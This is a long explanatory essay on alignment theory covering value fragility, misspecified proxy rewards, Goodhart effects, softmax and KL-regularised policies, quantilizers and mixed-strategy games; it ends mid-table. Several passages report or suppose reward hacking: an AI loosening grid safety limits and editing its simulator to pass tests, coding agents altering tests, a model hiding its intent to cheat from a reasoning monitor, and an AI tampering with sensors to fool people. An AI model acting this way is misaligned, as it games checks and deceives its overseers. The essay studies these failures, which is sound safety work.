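Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. An agent with nearly all human values, but no desire for variety, might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another agent might value the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they are about anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might value everything except conscious experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure that such an agent is possible. He claims that more than one of these possible omissions would be fatal on its own, but not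 that every omission would be.

An intelligent agent would not reject endless repetition as pointless, because it would judge repetition by its own utility function, which does not penalize it. The agent also would not need boredom as a means to other ends. An agent with a fixed goal has reason to explore until it finds a good option, which it can then use over and over.

The argument also assumes that agents with the wrong values control the future and optimise it intensely. One commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of the essay, accepts that relentlessly optimising a badly chosen function would probably produce a dull universe, but thinks this could happen only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over all others.

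Whether omitting one component of value destroys all of it depends on how the components combine. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of a resource among ten goods. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, the best division is 10 units each, for a total value of 31.6. An agent that ignores one good gives 11.1 units to each of the other nine, for a total of 30.0, which is about 5% less. If value is instead the tenth root of the product of the ten amounts, the same omission reduces it from 10 to 0. Yudkowsky's examples are plausible cases of the second kind, since a good experience seems to lose most of its value if it is the only one that ever occurs, but they don't show how many components of human value work this way.

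### Omitted attributes and limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which leaving anything that matters out of a utility function leads to an arbitrarily large loss of true utility. In the paper's model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, such as wealth, health and clean air. The true utility function increases with every attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from being high at once. Each attribute has a minimum value. A designer gives a robot a proxy utility function that increases with some attributes and ignores the rest, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

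If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its utility function includes.

This may not matter much if the minimum is tolerable. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, which can't add up to more than 10, and the true utility is (1 − e^−x) + (1 − e^−y). The best state has 5 of each and is worth 1.99. A robot that cares only about x pushes y to its minimum:

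| Minimum of y | Final x | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 15 | −146 |
| −10 | 20 | about −22,000 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem has two conditions. The minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or worse than u. Under these conditions, however low we set u, a low enough minimum ensures that the robot ends up with utility of u or less. The compactness condition holds in the example because extra x eventually adds almost no utility, while each further unit of y lost reduces utility by more than the last. It would fail if utility were x + y, because the robot could then raise x to 1,000 by lowering y to −990 and the total would still be 10.

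The harm may appear only after a period of improvement. In one of their examples, the designer of a website that recommends content cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 each, the omitted two start at 7 each, and the members of each pair change together.

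| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, resources add seven times as much true utility when spent on revenue or engagement as when spent on diversity or well-being. Increasing the proxy therefore raises true utility at first, even though the proxy omits diversity and well-being. Once all four attributes are at 5, the designer should stop the robot, because any further gain in the proxy lowers true utility.

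Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the proxy contains the attributes on which resources currently do the most good, small gains in the proxy raise true utility, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny rise in revenue, and then the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. The designer can also keep revising the proxy. If the robot can hold every attribute outside the current proxy fixed, and the designer always builds the proxy from the attributes on which resources do the most and the least good, the process converges to the best possible state. Holding the other attributes fixed is hard in practice, because the designer may not know what they all are.

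The model assumes that attributes are linked only by competition for resources, but pursuing one thing often produces another. A comment on *On the fragility of values*, an online essay, points out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide though nobody is trying to maximise it. Something valuable that the proxy omits could survive in the same way, as a by-product or because it is useful. But it would last only as long as it stayed useful, so this wouldn't preserve boredom in Yudkowsky's example if exploration eventually stopped being useful.

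### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy's expected value but lowers expected true utility. A cautious designer might therefore want an unhackable proxy.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot chooses a definite set of rooms, because it never ranks one set strictly above another that is truly better. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

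Ignoring differences in value can also be harmless or harmful, depending on their size. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each room as 1. This proxy is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the attic and bedroom are together worth only 2.5.

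These successes disappear if the robot can randomise. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, cleaning the attic with probability 1/2 has an expected utility of 0.5, and cleaning the kitchen for certain has an expected utility of 0. Each room is really worth 1, so the true expected utilities are 0.5 and 1, and the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

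Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if every policy is available, including those that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true utility function does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value.

This is because expected utility is linear. We can again draw the two utility functions as arrows, after removing any part that affects all policies equally. If the arrows point the same way, the rankings are identical. If they don't, some direction makes an angle of less than 90° with the proxy's arrow and more than 90° with the true one. Moving a policy slightly in that direction raises the proxy and lowers true utility. When the agent can vary its probabilities freely, it can start from a policy with room to move in any direction.

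For example, suppose the true b is 0.48 in the choice among Risky, Hedge and Safe, and the proxy uses 0.45. Both functions rank Hedge first, Risky second and Safe third. But the proxy ranks Risky above a coin toss between Hedge and Safe (0.5 against 0.4875), while the true utility function ranks the coin toss above Risky (0.51 against 0.5).

If we consider only a finite list of policies, at least two of which have different visit frequencies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true utility function. To find one, we gradually change the true function until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. For instance, if the agent can't randomise and the true b is 0.48, a proxy with b = 0.5 is unhackable because it makes Risky and Safe tie without reversing any pair. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy doesn't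 make such proxies possible, because the agent can still vary some of them slightly in every direction.

Being unhackable is a very strict standard. The proxy here fails it, even though switching from the coin toss to Risky lowers utility by only 0.01 and an agent that fully maximised the proxy would correctly choose Hedge. The definition also counts disagreements that an agent is unlikely to encounter. Skalse, Howe and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes probably won't discover how to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter much that its reward function would rank such a discovery too low. They conclude that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but also that a reward for a narrow task can't be unhackable with respect to everything people value. They recommend checking a policy learned from such a reward before using it.

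### Why true utility rises and then falls

People often call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. As an agent optimises the proxy, true utility often rises at first and later falls.

Diminishing returns produced this pattern in the website example, but it can occur even if both utility functions are linear. Suppose a worker has three free hours. An hour of sales adds 2 to the proxy and 1 to the true utility, while an hour of repairs adds 1 to the proxy and 3 to the true utility. Starting from zero hours of each, the worker increases the proxy most steeply by adding two hours of sales for every hour of repairs.

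| Stage | Sales | Repairs | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| All time in use | 2 hours | 1 hour | 5 | 5 |
| Proxy at its highest | 3 hours | 0 hours | 6 | 3 |

While the worker has time to spare, they spend more of it on both activities, and both utilities rise. Once all three hours are in use, the worker can raise the proxy only by moving time from repairs to sales, which lowers true utility. The same can happen in a Markov decision process when an improving policy reaches the boundary of the polytope of visit frequencies. The agent then has to move along the boundary, and a direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

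The true reward can fall suddenly as an agent optimises a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe two earlier studies, by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 and by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in 2022, in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then collapsed. Pan's group wrote flawed rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Better optimisation can also produce new kinds of behaviour. In a 2021 experiment, a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel and exceeded previous performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

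If the true reward rises before it falls, stopping the optimisation in time should avoid the harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule for stopping early, which prevented the fall in every case tried. However, the rule is pessimistic, so it often stops while the true reward could still rise. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

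### How much information a safe proxy needs

A designer can usually correct a reward function after seeing it fail, but may not be able to anticipate every failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the software still passes. Marklund et al. compare this to recent reports of coding agents that changed tests to improve their scores.

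One question is how much information about the true reward function a proxy must contain to be safe. In this setting, the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns what is possible in its environment. The agent then learns the environment fully and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy. Both reward functions depend only on outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines, both of which ignore what the designer wants. The first is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward function and might rearrange the whole world to do so. The definition is meant for situations where the second baseline is far worse than the first. It counts an expected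 reward as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, set between the expected rewards of the two baselines.

If a proxy avoids catastrophe, the number of bits of information it contains about the true reward function is at least

(1/p) × D(V, r), where D(V, r) = V log₂(V/r) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − r)).

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the chance that an agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the possible environments. The number r is the expected true reward from maximising the best arbitrary reward function, plus half a standard deviation. D is larger when r is closer to zero.

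A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). We sort the outcomes at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, which takes about D bits per group. Since the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others, and the total is about D/p bits.

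Suppose one outcome in 1,024 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent must reach a safe outcome 90% of the time. Then D is about 8.5 bits, and the proxy needs at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte.

A megabyte isn't prohibitive. D measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not a particular one, so if one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough, however long a full description of the outcome would be. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a much larger figure for a coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes in case most are unattainable. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or any given outcome is almost never attainable.

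The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about another that is almost identical. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same reward, but the rewards of different categories are still independent. The bound is the same except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable category.

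They argue that p may still be tiny, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable together or not at all. This is the most doubtful step, because if "the power stays on and nobody is hurt" were one category, and a capable agent could nearly always achieve it, p would be close to 1 and the factor 1/p would make almost no difference. The result is worrying only if no broad category of outcomes is both easy to identify as good and usually attainable.

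Even a very uninformative proxy can help if the agent optimises it only moderately. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive number of bits, optimising some proxy with at most that much information does better than the best uninformed policy. The result holds if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its uninformed behaviour, and if policies that seem equally good in advance sometimes differ in true value. It does not show whether a particular proxy will be useful or how strong the penalty should be.

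### Which differences are small

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) describes value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to importantly different results under extreme optimisation. The claim is plausible for some kinds of slight difference and false for others.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small differences in values would be catastrophic. She argues that people already disagree about values and would probably still disagree after long reflection, so human values cover a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, letting it shape the future would be no worse on average than letting some other person do so. To predict disaster, we therefore need to know how far an AI's values will be from ours and how much difference is too much, not just that they won't match exactly.

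She also objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a component of value completely, which tells us little about smaller changes. The example of the ten goods supports this. When value is the tenth root of the product of the amounts, an agent that ignores one good reduces value to zero. But if the agent gives that good half its proper weight, it allots 5.3 units to that good and 10.5 to each of the others. The value is then 9.8 instead of 10, a loss of less than 2%.

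Grace asks whether it would be a disaster for an AI to value satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, even if it applied this mistake across the universe. Suppose true utility is a weighted sum of components that are never negative, and each weight in the proxy is wrong by at most 1%. The proxy utility of every outcome is then between 0.99 and 1.01 times its true utility, so an agent that maximises the proxy achieves at least 0.99/1.01, or about 98%, of the best attainable true utility. The uniform distance between the proxy and true utility may be enormous if the amounts at stake are, but the share lost is still at most 2%.

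This guarantee fails if large gains and losses can nearly cancel. Suppose true utility is pleasure minus pain, and the proxy gives pain a weight of 0.99. A world with 1,000,000 units of pleasure and 1,005,000 of pain has a true utility of −5,000 but a proxy utility of 5,050. An agent that maximizes the proxy would choose this world over one with 5,000 units of pleasure and no pain.

Some human value systems also have whole components that others lack. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness and the least suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. The two groups are alike in many ways, but the classical utilitarian's ideal world is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarian's is empty. An AI's goals could therefore be within the range of human values and still be unacceptable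 to most people.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that a proxy within ε of the true utility function at every state is safe enough, because of the uniform regret bound. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that an agent maximising the sum of the right utility function and another one will still produce a good result if the second function can contribute only an amount that is trivial by the standards of the first. The difficulty is in specifying the right function.

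Jenner and Treutlein worry about a proxy that is almost perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. For example, an AI might tamper with every sensor that people rely on, so that they believe all is well when it isn't. A reward function trained on people's judgments of what they could see might give this outcome a very high reward. Nearly everyone would reject the outcome if they knew the truth, so the normal variation in human values is no reason to tolerate such an error.

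Grace's main evidence that AI systems can learn values accurately is that they had learned to generate realistic human faces. Leaving out the nose would be a serious error, and image generators almost never make it. Jenner and Treutlein reply that these systems produce typical examples of what they have learned, but achieving more than people can requires searching for something better than the examples. When researchers searched for the image that a face-recognising system of the time rated most highly, they didn't get a face. Similarly, in the example with a million options, an agent that picks typical options will almost certainly avoid the worthless one, while a maximiser will certainly choose it.

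They also disagree about whether more data would solve the problem. Grace expects the difference between learned and human values to shrink with more training data, although she accepts that it could be arbitrarily large if training produced an AI that only pretended to share our goals. More data should reduce random errors and errors from gaps in the examples. But if the people who judge the examples can't tell a good outcome from one in which an AI has tampered with the sensors, a proxy trained on more of their judgements will still make the same mistake.

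## Choosing with some randomness

A maximiser choosing between options worth 0.50 and 0.51 always takes the second, and if the two utilities are swapped, it always takes the first. An agent that chooses partly at random can take the better option only slightly more often than the other, so its behaviour can change gradually as the utilities change.

### A bonus for randomness

One way to get such an agent is to reward randomness itself. Suppose it has n actions with values Q(a) and takes each with probability π(a). The entropy of its choice is

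H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a).

Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and ln n if it takes all n equally often. The agent maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π),

where the temperature α > 0 sets how much randomness is worth compared with utility. As *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the usual reasons for this bonus are to encourage exploration and to smooth behaviour.

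At the best probabilities, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. An extra unit of probability on action a adds Q(a) − α ln π(a) − α to the total, so this quantity must be the same for every action. It follows that ln π(a) equals Q(a)/α plus a constant, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(b)/α), summing over all actions b.

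This is the softmax policy described earlier. Because entropy is strictly concave, this policy is the only optimal one, even when several actions have the same value.

An agent choosing between two actions at a temperature of 0.1 takes the second 47.5% of the time if its utility is 0.01 lower than the first's, and 52.5% of the time if it is 0.01 higher. A maximiser would go from never taking the second action to always taking it.

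Over many steps, Q must also include the entropy bonuses the agent will collect later, so the agent has a reason to go where it will have more good actions to choose from. In the three-by-three grid, an agent that tosses a coin at every tie takes each edge route twice as often as each middle route. An agent with an entropy bonus favours the middle square, because it can randomise again there. With γ = 0.9 and a temperature close to zero, it takes each edge route about 17.4% of the time and each middle route about 16.3%.

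### How far behaviour can move

Xu proves a limit on how much the softmax policy can change. If no reward changes by more than e, then in every state the total variation distance between the old and new policies (the largest change in the probability of any set of actions) is at most

e / (2α(1 − γ)).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because a change of e in every reward can change an action's value by up to e/(1 − γ), as it can for a maximiser. The temperature α appears because the policy depends on values divided by α, so halving α doubles the effect of any change in value.

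The 2 comes from the shape of the softmax function. Suppose some actions become better by a small amount D and all the others become worse by D. If the improved actions had total probability p, that total rises by about 2p(1 − p)D/α. The rise is largest when p is 1/2, where it is about D/(2α), so the agent's behaviour changes gradually even when it is most sensitive.

In the example with two actions, raising one utility by 0.01 and lowering the other by 0.01 reverses the difference between them. The bound allows a change of up to 5 percentage points, and the actual change is 4.996.

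The bound is much weaker for an agent that looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 0.1, rewards must stay within 0.0001 of their original values to guarantee that action probabilities change by at most 5 percentage points in each state. Small changes in each state can also add up over many steps. An agent with a 0.1% chance of departing from its usual routine at each step has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without doing so. If the chance of departing at each step rises to 0.2%, the 37% falls to 14%.

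### The price of smoothness

Since the softmax agent sometimes takes worse actions, it loses some expected utility. Let V* be the highest expected utility available without the bonus. The softmax policy has the highest total once we include the bonus, so its own expected utility plus its bonus must be at least V*. The bonus is at most α ln n per step, so the agent loses at most

α ln n / (1 − γ)

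over all steps, or α ln n in a single decision.

For two actions at a temperature of 0.1, the limit on the loss is 0.069. The actual loss is at most 0.028, which occurs when the actions' values differ by about 0.13. The loss is lower on either side of that difference, because a smaller difference makes each mistake less serious and a larger one makes mistakes less likely.

The agent takes the best action less often when it has more actions to choose from. Suppose one action is worth 1, all the others are worth 0, and the temperature is 0.1. With ten other actions, the agent takes the best one 99.95% of the time. With 50,000 others, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, it does so only 31% of the time, because the tiny probabilities of the bad actions add up. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) calls this the main drawback of softmax policies.

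Lowering the temperature reduces the loss faster than the bound suggests. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−Δ/α), where α is the temperature and Δ is the smallest gap in value between a suboptimal action and the best action in the same state. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, the loss is 0.027 at a temperature of 0.1 but only 0.000005 at 0.01. However, the lower temperature makes the agent up to ten times as sensitive to changes in utility.

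Both effects appear when the agent randomises over the policies Risky, Hedge and Safe, and b rises from 0.58 to 0.62.

| Temperature | Chance of Safe at b = 0.58 | Chance of Safe at b = 0.62 | Expected utility lost at b = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximiser) | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 27% | 73% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 45% | 0.020 |
| 1 | 34.1% | 34.8% | 0.032 |

At a temperature of 1, behaviour hardly changes because the agent pays little attention to utility in the first place.

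The best temperature may also depend on how quickly the problem is changing. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, study a learner whose best policy moves over time. They bound its loss at each step by the sum of a term proportional to drift/λ, for lagging behind, and a term proportional to λ, for needless randomness, where λ is the weight on entropy. The sum is smallest when λ is proportional to the square root of the drift, so if the best policy moves four times as fast, the weight should double. But their derivation also makes the learner's step size proportional to λ, and the larger steps, rather than the randomness, help it catch up, which weakens the result as evidence for randomness.

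### Staying close to a reference policy

An entropy bonus treats all actions alike, so the optimal policy depends on how we list them. Suppose someone is indifferent between the stairs and the lift. With one lift button she takes the lift half the time, but with two buttons that call the same lift she takes it two-thirds of the time.

A common alternative is to choose a reference policy π₀ and penalise the agent for departing from it. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions the agent takes. The best policy is then

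π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × exp(Q(a)/α).

If the reference policy takes all n actions equally often, the penalty is α(ln n − H(π)), so it has the same effect as the entropy bonus. Xu's stability bound also holds with the penalty, because the reference policy stays the same when the rewards change.

The agent's behaviour now depends on the reference as well as on its utilities. Suppose the second of two actions is better by 0.1 and the temperature is 0.1. If the reference takes each action half the time, the agent takes the second action 73% of the time. If the reference takes the second action only 1% of the time, the agent takes it 2.7% of the time. The second action would then have to be better by 0.46 for the agent to take it half the time. If the reference never takes an action, the agent never takes it, however good it is.

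Müller and Cayci give the corresponding limit on the loss, which is the temperature times the divergence of an optimal policy from the reference. With a temperature of 0.1 and a reference that takes the best action 1% of the time, the limit is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 per step. They also show that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the policy converges to the optimal policy closest to the reference. The reference therefore still determines which of several tied policies is chosen, even when the penalty is negligible.

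This makes it even harder to infer utilities from behaviour. At a temperature of 0.1, raising an action's utility by 0.1 has the same effect on its odds as multiplying its odds under the reference policy by e, or about 2.7. An observer who doesn't know the reference policy therefore can't tell whether an action is chosen often because it has higher utility or because the reference policy already favours it.

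Developers often use such a penalty when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The reference is the model as it was before this training. Xu argues that the penalty preserves what the model has already learned about language and breaks ties in favour of its existing style.

### Perturbing a language model's rewards

Xu also tested how sensitive a trained model is to its rewards, using a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model for text and images. Training used three kinds of prompt (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model.

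Model-1 and Model-2 were trained on the same prompts in the same proportions, with the same reward models for human values and general prompts but a slightly modified safety reward model. Model-3 had the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports large differences between Model-1 and each of the others on safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training data.

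These results show that small-looking changes in training can matter, but they don't establish that the models crossed a tie. Xu doesn't say how large the change to the safety rewards was, or how much two identically trained models would differ. The second figure matters because, as Xu acknowledges, training noise commonly makes results vary from run to run. Removing prompts also changes what the model learns from, not just how it weighs its rewards.

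All three runs included a penalty for leaving the reference policy, so even a perfectly optimised model would have changed continuously with its rewards. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001. For a single decision at a temperature of 0.001, Xu's bound allows behaviour to change completely once rewards move by 0.002. The training also normalised rewards within groups of eight responses to the same prompt. This usually means dividing by the spread of the rewards, which can turn a tiny difference between otherwise equal responses into a large one. Either the small penalty or the normalisation could produce an abrupt change without an exact tie.

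Most of the evidence in *The Policy Cliff* comes from other groups' experiments, which Xu reinterprets. In one, a model was rewarded for writing code that passed tests, and its rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. When researchers added a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and still cheated. In another, reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct answers from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of responses that obeyed every instruction about format and length fell from about 16% to 10.5%.

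Both cases fit the idea that models exploit whatever their rewards leave out. Neither isolates a small change in rewards, and Xu accepts that the size of the change in the cheating experiment is unknown.

In a third case, a model loses 0.0003 of reward for each token (a word-like unit of text) by which its reasoning misses a requested length. A correct answer earns 1, so missing the target by about 3,333 tokens loses as much reward as getting the answer wrong. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker between correct answers, but over long texts it can change which answers are worth finding as well as how the model expresses them.

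Language models are not exact maximisers in any of these experiments. Training stops after a limited number of noisy updates, and the model learns only from the responses it tries. A language model picks each token by turning scores into probabilities with a softmax function, but it is not necessarily a softmax agent in the sense above, because nothing guarantees that its scores are the values of its actions divided by a temperature. Xu lists as a limitation that the theory's quantitative predictions have not been systematically tested.

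### Good enough, or near the top

A satisficer also stops short of maximising, but without any bonus for randomness. It accepts any policy whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the agent keeps its current policy as long as that policy reaches it. If it starts with Hedge, it doesn't switch to Safe when b passes 0.6, because Hedge is still worth more than 0.5. It switches to Risky when b falls below 0.4, because Hedge then drops below the threshold and only Risky reaches it. So a satisficer switches less often than a maximiser, but just as abruptly.

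A threshold also doesn't determine which acceptable policy the agent will choose. *New paper* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post about work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, raises the concern that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that could be an acceptable way to reach the threshold.

Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks the actions by utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the best 10%.

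The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Suppose actions can cause some hidden harm, such as accidentally crashing the stock market while trying to make money on it, and the amount of harm is never negative. The expected harm is then at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution, or ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer, however badly the utility function describes the harm. The guarantee weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately, because two steps at q = 0.1 can make a pair of actions 100 times as likely.

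In the example of a million options where the highest-rated one is worthless, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks at random from the top 1,000. It chooses the worthless option one time in 1,000 and gets about 0.998 on average, while the maximiser gets 0.

Quantilizing limits the harm from an error, but it doesn't make behaviour continuous. With equal base probabilities on Risky, Hedge and Safe and q = 2/3, the agent chooses each of the best two with probability 1/2. Its behaviour no longer changes when b passes 0.4 or 0.6, because the same two policies stay on top, but it does change at b = 0.5, where Safe overtakes Risky for second place and the chance of Risky drops from 1/2 to 0. If all actions are equally good, a tiny change in utilities can replace the entire top 10% with a different 10%.

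### Several utility functions at once

Choosing the policy with the best worst case over a set of utility functions sometimes makes behaviour change gradually as the utilities change. As before, if one function gives two actions utilities of 1 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 1, the agent takes each action with probability 1/2. If the first function's 1 becomes 1.02, the probability of the first action falls only slightly, to 1/2.02, or about 49.5%.

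The smoothing depends on a conflict between the functions. If the agent knows only that b lies between a lower and an upper limit, no value of b is worse for any policy than the lower limit. The agent then acts like a maximiser who is certain that b equals the lower limit, and it switches policy abruptly when that limit passes 0.4 or 0.6.

Worst-case choice can also change when we rescale a utility function or add a constant to it, which makes no difference to a maximiser. In the example of the two actions, multiplying the second function by 10 leaves the preferences it represents the same, but the agent takes the first action with probability 10/11. If we instead add 1 to the second function, the agent takes the first action every time. Someone who uses this rule must therefore decide how to compare the zeros and units of different utility functions.

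A related rule uses a single utility function. Rostek (2010) describes agents that judge an action by one quantile of its possible outcomes, which can be anywhere from the worst to the best. Such an agent needs only the order of the outcomes. If it judges by the worst outcome, it chooses Safe for every b between 0 and 1, since Risky and Hedge could both lead to C. If it judges by the 60% quantile, counting up from the worst outcome, it chooses Risky for every such b. Changes in b have no effect until they alter the order, but at that point even a tiny change can matter.

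The standard approach to uncertainty about utility is to average. If the agent gives utility function uᵢ a probability wᵢ, a policy's average expected utility is

Σ wᵢ EU(π, uᵢ) = EU(π, Σ wᵢuᵢ).

The right-hand side is the expected utility of π under a single function, the weighted average of all the uᵢ. The agent therefore has one set of optimal policies, and its choice can jump at ties like any other maximiser's. Xu proves the corresponding result for a model that combines several reward functions with fixed weights in each state.

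Averaging reduces the effect of a change in any one function. If a function has a weight of 0.1, changing it by 0.01 moves the average by only 0.001. But averaging can create a tie that none of the functions had. Suppose the agent thinks b is either 0.5 or 0.7, with equal probability. Hedge is best by 0.05 in the first case and Safe by 0.05 in the second, but the average b is 0.6, where they tie. If the probability that b is 0.7 rises from 49% to 51%, the agent switches from Hedge to Safe.

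An agent that instead picked one of the two values at random, according to their probabilities, and then maximised utility using that value would choose Safe 49% of the time before the change and 51% after it. This smoothness would lower the agent's expected utility whenever the average clearly favoured one policy. If the value 0.7 had a probability of 90%, the agent would still choose Hedge 10% of the time, although Safe would be better by 0.04 on average.

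## When other players respond

So far, we have usually changed an agent's utility while holding the probabilities it faced fixed. We can't do that when outcomes depend on other people who can anticipate what the agent wants, because they may change their behaviour too. Game theorists call a policy in such a setting a strategy. A player's best response is any strategy with the highest expected utility given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others.

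Changing one player's utility directly affects only her own best responses. Every player's equilibrium behaviour can still change, and in some games only the other player's behaviour changes.

### Matching pennies with unequal payoffs

Suppose Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column, at the same time, chooses Left or Right. Their payoffs in cents are as follows, with Row's first:

| | Left | Right |
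|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because one player would always gain by switching. Both must therefore randomise, and a player does so only between options that tie for best. Let p be the probability of Left, q the probability of Top, and X Row's payoff at Top-Left, which is 80 here. Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom when

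Xp + 40(1 − p) = 40p + 80(1 − p), so p = 40/X.

Column is indifferent between Left and Right when

40q + 80(1 − q) = 80q + 40(1 − q), so q = 1/2.

Each player's payoffs determine what the other player does. When X, one of Row's payoffs, is 80, both players mix evenly. If X rises to 320 or falls to 44, Row still mixes evenly, but Column plays Left with probability 1/8 in the first case and 10/11 in the second.

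To see why, suppose X has risen to 320 and Column still plays Left half the time. Row would then always choose Top, so Column would do better by always choosing Right. Row is willing to mix only if Column plays Left rarely enough to offset the large prize. If Row favoured Top even slightly, Column would never play Left.

Column's response also takes away most of Row's gain. Row's expected payoff rises from 60 cents to only 75, because Top-Left now occurs one time in 16. If Column had kept mixing evenly, Row could have earned 180 cents by always choosing Top.

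Audits can work the same way. Suppose a manager saves $100 by keeping careless records but pays a fine if an auditor checks them. In equilibrium, the chance of an audit is $100 divided by the fine. Doubling the fine halves the number of audits but doesn't make the manager more careful, because how careless the manager is depends on the auditor's payoffs.

### What people do

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt had economics students at the University of Virginia play each version of this game once for real money. Fifty students played the symmetric version, 25 in each role.

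| Row's payoff at Top-Left | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
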